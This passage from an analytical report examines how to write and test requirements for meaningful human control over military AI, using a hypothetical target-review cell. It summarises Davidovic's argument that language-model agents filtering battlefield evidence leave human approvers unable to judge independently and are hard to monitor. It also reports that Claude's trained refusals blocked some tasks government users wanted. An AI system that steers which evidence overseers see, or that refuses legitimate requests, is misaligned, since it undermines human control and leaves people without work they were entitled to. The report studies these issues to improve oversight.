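- what happens to the nominations left over when the queue is too long.

A staff officer drafting a policy would think of the reviewers and the commander, and might easily overlook the other three.

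To find the overlooked ones, van Diggelen and colleagues write scenarios with the people who do the job, including "what-if" versions in which things go wrong. They then look for moments when one value has to give way to another, as when using a robot to search a house for terrorists reduces the residents' privacy but makes the neighbourhood safer. They want soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to take part. For the review cell, such a group might ask what happens if the video link drops, if an enemy barrage triples the number of nominations, or if displaced families move into a warehouse that is already on the list.

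Their central rule is that only people make moral decisions, although a machine may carry out a decision that people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does. They are less sure about a naval mine that waits for a ship's acoustic signature, or an uncrewed vessel told to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat, and they leave the boundary to expert judgement.

The rule is hard to apply to software like the review cell's. The order in which the software ranks nominations affects who gets attacked, so by their definition the ranking is itself a moral decision and the machine should not be making it. The headquarters could answer that the software only applies a ranking rule that an officer has approved. That is a fair answer only if the officer understands what the rule does in practice and didn't just sign a form.

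The most detailed framework for the people involved covers a system's whole lifecycle. A research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, published it in 2024. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) describes its nine stages: the period before development; research and development; procurement; testing; education, training and fitting the system to its users; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical employment; and review, reuse or retirement. Five activities run through every stage, including risk assessment and the handover of knowledge and responsibility between groups. The stages overlap and need not follow this order.

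By going through the nine stages, the headquarters finds people it would otherwise miss. A general chose the types of target, an engineer chose the training images, and a procurement official accepted the supplier's test results. An instructor decided what reviewers would practise. Later, an analyst may or may not compare the strikes with the nominations that led to them.

If the list is too long, nobody on it may feel responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues use an older term for this, "the problem of many hands". One way to shorten the list is to ask whether a different choice by each person could have changed which nominations reached the reviewers or how the reviewers treated them. The engineer stays on the list, and the technician who installed the screens probably comes off. Each requirement then needs one named owner, even if several people have to act on it.

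### What each person must be able to do

The AutoPractices Project's definition of human agency raises three questions for anyone writing requirements: what the person must understand and foresee, what they must decide and by when, and what they must be able to change.

A reviewer must understand which data led the software to nominate a target and what the software tends to confuse. She must decide within ten minutes whether the evidence supports the label. Her decision must also have a lasting effect, which is easy to neglect. If she rejects a grain store and the software nominates it again an hour later under a new number, her rejection has changed very little.

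She may also need more than two options. One theme Nadibaidze drew from specialists' answers is that AI systems should not narrow people's options, for instance by reducing their part to "a veto or nominal approval". A choice between pass and reject is close to that. A reviewer who could also hold a nomination, send it to a colleague or ask for another drone flyover would have more room to act on her doubts.

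The officer who sets the software's confidence level must understand how many more wrong nominations a lower level would let through, decide what level is acceptable before the operation starts, and be able to raise it if the reviewers keep rejecting nominations. The commander must know which checks a passed nomination has been through and which nobody has made.

People can make some of these decisions earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem comes up, from real-time control, exercised while it is happening. Prior control allows more time to think than real-time control, but with less knowledge of the situation. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late corrections.

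They express these choices as team design patterns, reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Their example is a surveillance drone flying low over an area where civilians may turn up. In one pattern, a person watches the feed, notices the civilians and decides whether to fly the drone higher to protect their privacy. In another, people forbid low flight over civilians before the mission and the drone complies. In a third, the machine detects a morally sensitive situation and hands the decision to a person. In the review cell, the headquarters could bar nominations inside any known hospital compound in advance, and leave reviewers to handle sites it doesn't yet know about, such as a clinic that opened yesterday.

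The AutoPractices Project's toolkit, published in January 2026, applies the three questions to the whole life of a system. It contains 54 sets of practices. Most belong to one of the nine stages, five apply to all of them, and a table shows which parts of agency each set supports. The project asked its 49 specialists open questions in a survey and interviews, discussed a first map of the answers at two workshops, and then asked the 21 workshop participants to comment on a draft. The specialists' answers mostly concerned the early stages of a system's life.

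Its practices include recording whether the training data came from a single region, showing the reviewer the data points that produced a nomination, and having more than one operator review a targeting decision. According to the project, defence organisations already apply many of these practices to other military systems, but some need renewed attention when a system uses AI.

The table marks 42 of the 54 sets of practices as helping people to understand and foresee what a system does and 41 as helping them to deliberate and decide in time, but only 27 as helping them to act to affect its use. None of the seven sets in the education and training stage has the mark for acting, although the cross-cutting set on training does. The imbalance may only reflect which practices specialists find easiest to name, and the number of practices doesn't measure their importance. Still, a headquarters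 that worked down the list could end up with well-informed reviewers who can't change much.

### Writing the requirement and choosing a measure

The toolkit tells testers to use precise metrics and not just a checklist, but it gives no figures of its own, so it doesn't set requirements in the engineer's sense. The most useful source for wording requirements is the NATO research group HFM-330, whose draft examples Boardman and McNeish reproduce.

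The example requirements are based on six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each dimension becomes a "SHALL" statement. The one for time says that a system with AI functions SHALL provide [sufficient time] for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, make a decision and carry it out. Each project must replace the bracketed words with its own figure and an acceptance test.

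These templates make it harder to leave something out. A team that has filled in the brackets for time and for understanding of the system will notice if the one for prediction is blank. But the whole dispute is over what to write in the brackets. Two armed forces could adopt the same sentence, and one could fill in "ten minutes" where the other fills in "twenty seconds".

Requirements also differ in whom they bind. Most of the NATO examples require the system to provide something, much as the Pentagon's directive requires a design that allows judgement. Software that leaves a nomination open for ten minutes meets such a requirement even if the reviewer approves the nomination after one. The review cell therefore needs some requirements about what the system and the work schedule make possible, and others about what people actually do.

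Measures create a problem of their own because people start to work towards them. If the headquarters logs how long each nomination stays open on a screen, reviewers will keep it open for the required ten minutes, but some will spend most of that time on something else. The detection rate is closer to what the headquarters cares about, but whether it can replace the ten-minute requirement depends on the purpose of the review. Suppose trials showed that reviewers caught 90% of wrong nominations in six minutes. That would be enough time if the review were only meant to catch errors, but not if the headquarters also wanted someone to have given real thought to each place it may bomb. The policy should state which purpose the time requirement serves.

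Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for laboratory trials. The first uses questionnaires and interviews to record whether people feel in control. The second, "moral ability", covers whether they had the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well. For the third, team members say afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The second is the most useful for the review cell and the hardest to specify. Feeling in control is weak evidence by itself, since a reviewer who trusts faulty software may feel entirely in command. But a reviewer who feels she is not in control has probably noticed something worth investigating.

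The last step is to write down what would show that the cell has failed. This is best done before the software goes into service, while nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, published in *Laws* in 2022, sets out how the elements of control depend on one another. Awareness informs both "weaponeering" (matching a weapon and its settings to the target) and the limits people place on the context of use. Awareness and those limits make prediction possible, and accountability depends on all of them. Because a fault in awareness affects all the other elements, it makes sense to check awareness first.

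The article lists three ways awareness fails: people don't understand the system, trust it too much, or lack context about where it is operating. A reviewer who passes the grain store may not have known that the software confuses the two kinds of building, may have known but deferred to it anyway, or may have had only a month-old picture of the site. If the failure criterion records only "missed", the results won't show which of these happened.

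### Six requirements for the review cell

The table applies the procedure to the hypothetical. The ten minutes and the 90% come from the policy, and the rest follows from asking what each person needs.

| Who | Requirement | Measure | Evidence of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer who sets the confidence level | Must foresee how a change in the level will affect the number of wrong nominations | His forecast against the result of a trial | The forecast is outside an agreed margin, or nobody can name the officer |
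| Reviewers | Must foresee where the software is likely to go wrong | Their predictions on recorded cases they have not seen | They predict no better than people who have never used the software |
| Reviewers | Must have, and use, ten minutes to check each nomination against a source other than the software | Working time per nomination, and which sources they opened, with the software running at its full rate | Passed nominations with less time, or with no other source opened |
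| Reviewers | Must detect at least 90% of wrong nominations | The share they reject of wrong nominations planted in a realistic exercise | They let through more than one in ten |
| Reviewers | Must be able to keep a rejected object off the list until new evidence arrives | A search for rejected objects that the software nominates again | An object returns under a new number with nothing new behind it |
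| Head of the review cell | Must be able to slow or stop the software, and must send nothing unreviewed to the commander | An unannounced drill in which nominations outrun the reviewers | The queue keeps growing after the order to slow down, or an unreviewed nomination gets through |

The table shows, before any trial, that four reviewers cannot give ten minutes to every nomination the software produces. Unless something changes, the head of the cell will have to start holding nominations back in the first hour. It is better for the headquarters to discover this in planning than during an offensive, when the easiest way to clear the queue is to shorten the reviews.

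The 90% requirement also needs a limit on how many correct nominations reviewers may reject. Without one, a cautious cell can meet the figure by approving almost nothing, and the launchers it wrongly rejects will go on firing. Setting that limit means weighing the risk to people near a wrong target against the risk to people the launchers are firing at. Whoever is accountable for the campaign should make that choice, rather than the software supplier or the reviewers alone.

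Meeting a detection requirement does not determine how many wrong nominations reach the commander. If the software's error rate doubles and the reviewers still catch 90% of the wrong nominations, twice as many get through. The first row of the table therefore matters as much as the fourth, although watching the reviewers work would reveal nothing about it.

Requirements can also conflict. More sources on the screen may help a reviewer understand a case but leave less time to think about it. And a set of requirements that works for one system may fail once someone connects it to another. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. In the review cell, a second program might rank the passed nominations for the commander and treat "passed" as "certain". Boardman and McNeish add that staff may have to reassess control quickly,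 in the field, when the surroundings or the chain of command change. They expect this to be difficult and offer no procedure for it.

### What the methods produce and who has tried them

The NATO group's full report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, from the NATO Science and Technology Organization, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). According to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade news site, the report identifies 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to metrics for situational awareness and training for organisations. It also presents a "holistic bowtie model" that links the individual operator with the system, the organisation and society. The group found no universal solution and hopes the 17 methods will lead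 to further research into practical solutions.

| Method | What a user gets | Where it helps most | Trial so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Laws* article (2022) | Five elements of control and how they depend on one another | Tracing a failure to its cause | A conceptual framework |
| Van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) | Steps for analysis, design and evaluation; patterns for dividing work | Finding the moral decisions | Eight soldiers in virtual reality, with an imagined robot |
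| IEEE framework (2024) | Nine stages and five continuing activities | Finding the people | Used to organise the AutoPractices research |
| AutoPractices toolkit (2026) | 54 sets of practices matched to stages and parts of agency | Stating what people must be able to do | Workshop discussion of an invented underwater swarm |
| NATO group (2025) | 17 possible methods and a model linking them; draft requirements from earlier work | Wording the requirement | Offered as a basis for further research |

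The Dutch trial is the closest of these to a test. The Dutch Ministry of Defence wanted to know what control over medium-sized robots would involve, so van Diggelen and colleagues imagined an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with the abilities they expected such machines to have in about eight years. In their scenario, there has been an explosion in a block of flats in the fictional country of Maresland, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team of three soldiers and five robots searches for survivors while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Eight soldiers walked through the scenario in virtual reality on a treadmill.

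Several participants said that control was important but should not mean more work, such as having to approve many of the robot's activities. The researchers had not planned for that, and they added a requirement to limit the communication load in the next version. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they could not tell what it was doing.

The trial shows that putting users into a scenario early can expose a missing requirement while it is still easy to add. It cannot show that the method produces better control, because only eight people tried an early design of an unbuilt robot, the trial had no weapon in it, and nobody compared the result with that of a team that had designed the robot in the ordinary way. The soldiers' complaint also applies to the review cell, where the obvious response to a bad strike would be to add another approval.

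There is less evidence for the other methods. The AutoPractices scenario usefully got specialists to argue about trade-offs, but no navy built the swarm. None of the published accounts reports that an armed force derived its requirements with one of these methods, fielded the system, and found that its people caught more errors or exercised better judgement. Boardman and McNeish write that "significant further work" is needed to develop specific methods. A headquarters still has good reasons to use the steps, mainly that they expose gaps such as the unreviewed nominations, but their benefit has not been measured.

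Van Diggelen (2023), in a summary of *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, suggests that the field may resemble safety research in its early days. Cars, aircraft and factories came first, and training programmes, safety officers and technical standards followed over many years. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because safety researchers could count crashes, but if the review cell's members slowly stop thinking about what they approve, there may be nothing to count until someone investigates a strike.

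### Who should write the requirements

Rules can come from above, as treaties, directives or principles that others have to apply, or from below, from what engineers, testers and operators find works. The AutoPractices Project describes its toolkit as bottom-up governance and gives two reasons for this approach. First, more detailed international rules are unlikely soon, because talks move slowly and rivalry between states has made them harder. Second, armed forces are already using AI in targeting, and their daily practices are determining what people regard as an acceptable amount of control, whether or not anyone intended this.

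Another reason is that the people who do the job know things about it that outsiders don't. A reviewer would know by the end of her first shift that the review cell's software nominates the same building twice under different numbers, which a diplomat in Geneva has no way of knowing. Requirements written by people far removed from the work can also be impossible to meet, and people then learn to meet them only on paper.

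But the project itself argues that present practice is leading towards "a compromised, diminished quality of human control", much as Bode and Watts had concluded about air defence. If so, a rule book compiled from practice could make weaker control the official standard. If the headquarters observed its reviewers for a month, found that they spent two minutes on each nomination, and wrote two minutes into the policy as established practice, reviewers who had been falling short would then be complying with the policy. People who write their own rules also have an interest in rules they already satisfy, and a supplier who helps write them has an interest in speed.

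The project replies that it asked lawyers, ethicists and campaigners, as well as officers and engineers, what would strengthen human agency and what would damage it, rather than what they currently do. It aims to replace the drift towards nominal control with a deliberate standard. It also keeps its practices separate from legal obligations, which apply regardless of practice.

This answers the objection for the toolkit's contents, since few of the 54 sets would be easy to follow. It works less well for how organisations apply them. Each organisation is meant to take stock of its resources, review its current practices and select priorities, and the toolkit relies on everyone involved acting in good faith. A short-staffed headquarters could select the practices it already follows, leave those that need more staff or money for later, and truthfully report that it uses the toolkit.

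So a requirement needs both approaches, but for different parts. People above the users, who are not trying to clear the queue, should set the purpose, the minimum, and a rule about who may lower the minimum and on what grounds. The users are better placed to work out the checks, the measure and the signs of failure.

The basis for a figure also matters. The headquarters could set the initial figure by timing how long careful reviewers take to complete the required checks when they have no queue. If it later cuts the figure from ten minutes to eight, the file should record who approved the change and whether the checks had become faster or the queue had grown.

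## Setting limits, designing and buying the system

Reviewers can spend ten minutes on a nomination only if the software pauses until they finish, and they can check it against other sources only if someone has bought access. Planners, designers and buyers make these choices long before the reviewers start work. The AutoPractices Project assigns 11 of its 54 sets of practices to the stage before development begins, more than to any other stage.

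### Limits on use

A system's use limits are the targets, places, times and conditions for which an armed force has approved it. An order for the radar-hunting munition might let it attack one radar of a named type, inside a ten-kilometre square, within an hour of launch, provided no civilians are near the radar.

Limiting the area reduces the number of things the weapon can mistake for its target. Suppose the region has, on average, two civilian transmitters per 100 square kilometres that resemble the stored profile, and the seeker mistakes one in twenty of them for the target. Over the full square, the expected number of false matches is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, or about one for every ten flights. Halving each side of the square cuts the area to a quarter and the expected number to 0.025, or about one for every forty flights.

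A limit on duration keeps the commander's assessment from going out of date. If people enter the square at random, once every two hours on average, the probability that someone has arrived *t* hours after her last check is 1 − e^(−t/2). That is 39% after an hour and 12% after fifteen minutes. These numbers are invented, and real arrivals are not random; for example, families come home for lunch. But even with rough figures like these, a planner can see which limit to tighten.

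A limit on the number of engagements matters most when errors repeat. If someone has stored the wrong target profile, twenty munitions may all make the same mistake. An order that allows one attack and then requires someone to check the result stops the error after the first attack.

Limits that depend on whether civilians are present are the hardest to build in, because a seeker designed to detect radar signals cannot detect people. Planners have to convert these limits into something the weapon or its crew can apply, such as a zone around a village that the munition may not enter, or a drone check for civilians within ten minutes of launch.

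Decision-support software needs limits too. The headquarters could approve its software to nominate ammunition stores as targets but not houses, and cap nominations at 24 an hour, the most its reviewers can examine. It should also decide early how long the software may be in use before someone must review or retest it.

### When limits can replace a supervisor

Wood's argument that a commander can control a munition nobody can recall depends on limits like these. They can replace minute-by-minute supervision under four conditions:

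- the facts that justified the attack are likely to hold until the time runs out;
- the sensors can tell the target from whatever else is likely to be there;
- the weapon enforces the limits by itself;
- no new question of judgement is likely to come up in flight.

A munition that spends fifteen minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for a warship's radar can meet all four. It usually cannot do so over a town, because people move about and the danger to them changes. Limits are also a poor substitute when the targets are people, because a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a boundary set an hour earlier does not reflect that.

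An enemy can also defeat a limit on purpose, for example by placing a decoy transmitter next to a clinic. If the enemy blocks or fakes satellite signals, a weapon that uses them to find its position may leave its square. Such a weapon needs a second way to estimate its position, or a flight too short for the error to matter.

Tight limits reduce military effectiveness. The radar may drive out of the square, and a commander who has lost it twice will ask for a larger square. The order should therefore name who may widen a limit and require that person to assess the larger area afresh.

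### Matching the intervention to the risk

The AutoPractices Project recommends classifying what a system does in the use of force and deciding how much risk is acceptable, which it treats as partly a political choice. It then recommends assigning forms of human intervention to each level of risk, with more intervention at higher levels. Its examples are cross-checking the system's outputs, limiting the speed of decisions, and overriding or deactivating the system.

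These interventions deal with different problems. Cross-checking against an independent source can catch a wrong label. A delay helps if new information is likely to arrive or someone uses the time to look for it. A veto stops a single attack, while a shutdown is for a fault that affects everything the system does, such as interference that fills a radar screen with nonexistent missiles.

The rule that more risk calls for more intervention works badly for the ship's gun, which could destroy an airliner but leaves no time to confirm each shot. It seems better to sort uses by how much harm a mistake would do and how much time a person has to prevent it. Where the harm is great and the time is short, people have to decide beforehand by setting limits. If no adequate limits exist, the force should not use the system for that purpose.

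| Use | Likely harm from a mistake | Time to act | Intervention that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting routine drone video | An analyst misses something | Hours | Spot checks on what the software discarded |
| Nominating buildings | A strike on a grain store or a home | Minutes to hours | Cross-checking, with a delay for any place new to the list |
| Listing named people | The wrong man dies | Hours to days | Two separate checks, then active approval |
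| Munition with a radio link | A strike on a civilian radar | Perhaps a minute | Tight limits and a veto |
| Ship's gun on automatic | Destruction of an airliner | Seconds | Limits set beforehand; shutdown for a general fault |

A veto and an approval can look almost the same on a screen, but if nobody responds, the attack goes ahead unless the system requires active approval. A designer who presets one or the other has made an important decision about the use of force, perhaps without noticing.

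Operators also need a fallback when they shut a system down. Switching off the gun during a missile attack leaves the ship undefended unless the crew can still fight in manual mode. This is one reason the AutoPractices Project wants planners to ask, before development, whether routine use of a system will erode the skills people would need without it.

### When communications fail

Someone has to decide in advance what a weapon does if it loses its radio link. It can break off the attack, continue to a target a person has already approved, or keep searching for targets within its limits. The Pentagon's directive allows only the first two for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

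An enemy can exploit whatever a weapon is designed to do when it loses contact. A cheap jammer is a good defence against a weapon that returns to base, and it cuts off human supervision of one that keeps searching. A veto that depends on a radio link becomes automatic permission when the link fails. Before approving a weapon with such a veto, officials should therefore ask whether they would approve the same weapon without one. If they would not, the weapon must stop its attack when it loses the link.

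A broken link can be less obvious in decision-support software. If the drone feed stops, the map may still show a farmyard as empty because nobody was there forty minutes ago. The screen should show the age of each item, and a target nomination should expire when the information it is based on gets too old.

### What the screen shows, and in what order

An interface designer has to decide how to show uncertainty, sources and alternatives. A reviewer who sees "Ammunition store, 87%" can't judge how far to trust the score unless she knows whether about 87 in 100 past nominations with that score were correct, and whether those cases came from similar terrain and weather. Adding the alternative, "grain store, 11%", would help her more than another decimal place, because it gives her something specific to look for, such as farm lorries at the gate.

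She also needs to see where the evidence came from, because two reports may seem to confirm each other when both rest on the same intercepted call. The commander needs alternatives too, so a ranked list of targets should include the option of waiting.

It is harder to decide whether people should judge before they see the machine's advice. In the aircraft-recognition experiments described earlier, participants answered first, and some still changed their answers to follow wrong advice. Judging first therefore does not remove automation bias. The experiments cannot show how much judging first reduces the bias, because no participants saw the advice first.

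There is still a good practical argument for having people record their own answer before they see the software's, because the headquarters can then see how often the software changes their minds and in which direction. In the review cell, the software has to pick the building, so a reviewer cannot work entirely without it, but she could look at the images without the label and write down what she thinks the building is.

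This takes time. Four reviewers have 240 minutes between them each hour. If the unlabelled step adds two minutes to a ten-minute review, they complete 20 reviews an hour instead of 24. If tracing the sources adds three more minutes, they complete 16. Using the unlabelled step on a random quarter of nominations, without tracing the sources, would reduce the total by only about one review an hour and would still show whether reviewers were drifting towards the software's answer. The ship's gun leaves no time for these steps, so its display should show the few things that would change the decision, such as a civilian air route.

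### Agents that assemble the picture

A careful interface can still mislead if something upstream has already chosen the evidence. Armed forces are increasingly interested in using language-model agents for this work. Such an agent combines a language model, trained on huge amounts of text, with memory, external tools and software that lets it plan and act. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that when these agents merge battlefield data, the human judgement that the UN texts and national policies call for becomes unachievable. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

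1. With older tools, people decided in advance what the software should flag, trust or discard.
2. An agent can choose which sensors to use and when to consult a person. It interprets conflicting reports, breaks a commander's general instruction into smaller goals, and draws on its memory of earlier decisions.
3. The agent therefore settles which data people see, which sensors to believe, and what the commander's intent means in practice.
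4. These choices largely determine which target reaches a person and how strong the case for attacking it looks.
5. So the person who approves the strike does not make the decisions that drive the outcome.

She compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, but the officer has determined the result.

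Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that engineers and testers exercise judgement beforehand. She replies that the agent's own reasoning in the field leaves too wide a gap between their decisions and the result. The second is that people could monitor the agent. She replies that nobody can follow thousands of data streams at once, so a second AI system would have to do it, which would raise the same problem. The third is that a person still makes the final decision, but she argues that approving a target on evidence the agent selected is not independent judgement.

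The first step overstates the difference from older tools. The classifier that learned to recognise snow instead of wolves also used a cue nobody had chosen. People filter evidence too, as the officer in Davidovic's comparison does, and commanders have always relied on staff to decide what they see. Selection alone therefore does not defeat judgement. The omission did so much damage because the prosecutor had no other way to get the video, which a defence lawyer might have found.

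An armed force could provide such a route by letting staff search the raw reports without going through the agent. Random checks of the discarded reports can reveal a repeated error but are unlikely to catch a single crucial report. Suppose the agent discards 10,000 reports an hour and an analyst reads 50 of them at random. The chance of catching one particular report is 0.5%. But if 2% of the discarded reports share an error, such as the agent treating mentions of children as irrelevant, the chance of finding at least one is 64% after an hour (1 − 0.98^50) and 98% after four hours. Protecting a particular building therefore requires someone to search for everything known about it before the strike.

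The headquarters can also test the argument directly by planting the equivalent of the alibi video in an exercise and seeing whether the staff find it. Another test is to give the agent the same reports several times, in a different order each time. If the top target changes, whom the force attacks depends partly on the order in which reports happen to arrive.

Davidovic is right that a final approval is not enough. Her conclusion probably holds where nobody has time to open the raw reports, but "unachievable" seems too strong where people have time and a separate route to the evidence. She regards a ban as the logical result of her argument but thinks it is unrealistic. Her other proposals include new test methods and controls that no language model interprets. A buyer could specify such a control, for example a fixed rule that sends every report of civilians near a proposed target straight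 to the reviewer.

### Legal review of a product that changes

Legal review is easiest when a weapon has a fixed design and one purpose. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) identifies three difficulties in reviewing AI. Suppliers may have built the software for civilian purposes, it may change after deployment, and users may find new functions for it. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later experimented with it and began using it for targeting. A lawyer who had approved it for video analysis would not have assessed its use in targeting.

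Change after deployment may be easier to manage than it sounds, because many machine-learning models do not learn once they are in use. In the court case discussed below, the parties did not dispute that one major supplier's deployed models stay fixed, and that the supplier has to train a new model to replace an old one. A review can therefore approve a numbered version, and a replacement can trigger a new review and new tests. But the same model can give different results if its data feed, instructions or confidence threshold changes, so the approval should record those too. Software that keeps learning in the field needs a stricter rule, because it has no stable version to approve.

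Assaad and Dorsey also think that Lavender and Habsora could, in principle, have met the formal criteria of a legal review. They see the problem less in the design than in how staff used such systems, at great speed and scale. If reviewers check only whether a lawful use exists, almost any decision-support system will pass. A review would do more if reviewers approved the software together with limits on its use, for instance "for nominating ammunition stores, at no more than 24 an hour", and required another review for any use beyond those limits.

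### What to put in the contract

In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) describe procurement rules as a form of "soft law". A tender can require transparency, tests for bias and resistance to deliberate deception, and companies that want the contract have to comply. They also suggest standard certificates for AI safety, modelled on those for military software and cybersecurity. Assaad and Dorsey would make proof of legal compliance a condition of purchase.

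For the review cell, the contract could require the supplier to disclose where the training images came from, which regions or seasons they lack, which objects the software is known to confuse, and what changed in each version. The headquarters needs the right to keep its own logs and to test every version itself before use, on data the supplier has not seen. It also needs prompt warning of faults that other customers find.

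These terms are easiest to obtain before signature, when the buyer can still choose another supplier. Pressure to buy quickly makes them harder to obtain. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* on a Pentagon memo aimed at reforming lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Faster buying can be sensible when drones are already attacking troops, but if officials leave out a right to test to save a month, it may be expensive to add later.

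### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the supplier clause

A contract can also restrict the buyer. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

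On 27 February 2026, the day of a Pentagon deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

Two courts then reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

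Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

The dispute was partly about whether the supplier could interfere with a system in use. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, see the Pentagon's prompts, or enforce its usage terms by technical means. The appeals majority noted that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done. In one incident, Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial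 version. Both findings can be true, because a company that cannot control a model after deployment still influences its behaviour through training.

Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reasonable concern about any language model. In the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

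The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) addresses supplier interference in general terms. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

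The case for this clause is strong. A crew should not lose its air defence software during an attack because of a contract dispute, and a commander cannot foresee what a system will do if someone else can change it without the commander's knowledge. But the armed force needs its own means of shutting down a faulty system, since the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. And because a supplier that discovers a serious fault can no longer withdraw the product, the contract should require the supplier to warn the force at once and should name the officer who decides what to do.

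The clause is unclear about trained refusals, because a model that declines certain requests might count as one whose maker can "prevent use". Buyers could reduce the uncertainty by asking suppliers to disclose known refusals and by testing for others before fielding the system, so that a crew does not discover one during an operation.

### Who should set the limits

Neither court decided whether a supplier's limits on military use are wise. The district court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and the appeals majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

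Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that elected leaders and commanders answer for the use of force, whereas company executives do not. A headquarters that uses software from ten suppliers would also find it hard to follow rules that varied by supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic had proposed in a meeting that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions to one of its limits. That would not work in combat. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

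On the other side, a supplier may know better than its customer how a product fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A lawful use can still exceed what the system does reliably, so permitting "all lawful uses" cannot replace use limits. Anthropic also argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. A company is also normally free to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to.

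These arguments are partly about different kinds of limit. Some limits depend on evidence, such as whether a model can tell a tank from a bulldozer. The supplier should have to state what it knows, the armed force should test the model, and an official who wants to go beyond the stated limit should have to record the evidence for that. Other limits are public decisions, such as whether the state should watch its citizens or let machines select human targets. A company's refusal is a weak way to make these decisions, because the state may be able to buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

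But if the executive alone interprets "lawful", those who use the system also set its limits. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly responsible for AI at the US National Security Agency, argues that the authority to set limits belongs with Congress. Michael Horowitz adds that accountability within the chain of command works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Congress is the better place to make the public decisions, though it can also leave the main terms undefined, as the Senate committee's draft does.

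Anthropic's two limits would then need different treatment. Its objection to autonomous warfare rested largely on reliability, so better test results could answer much of it. Its objection to mass surveillance rested more on what a government should be allowed to do, and a more accurate model might increase that worry.

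## Testing whether people can exercise judgement

Testing the review cell's software and its reviewers separately does not show how many of the software's mistakes the reviewers will catch. Suppose the supplier shows that 90 of every 100 nominations are correct, and the headquarters finds that its reviewers also label 90 of 100 buildings correctly. The chance that both are wrong is 1% (0.1 × 0.1) only if the buildings the software gets wrong are no harder than usual for people to label. Often they are harder, because a grain store with lorries queuing at the gate can look like an ammunition store to anybody. If reviewers catch only half of the software's mistakes, five wrong nominations in every hundred will get through, instead of one.

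The headquarters therefore has to test people and software together. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, notes that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires testers to evaluate how the model interacts with "the human-machine team" and the rest of the system.

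The test also needs realistic conditions. Rested reviewers will probably do well with four nominations an hour and an enemy who hides nothing, but the real cell will face 60 an hour at the end of a night shift, and an enemy who parks a wooden decoy launcher beside a clinic. An exercise with only real missiles would have made the Patriot crews of 2003 look better than they were, because false alarms were their weak point.

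### Running the test

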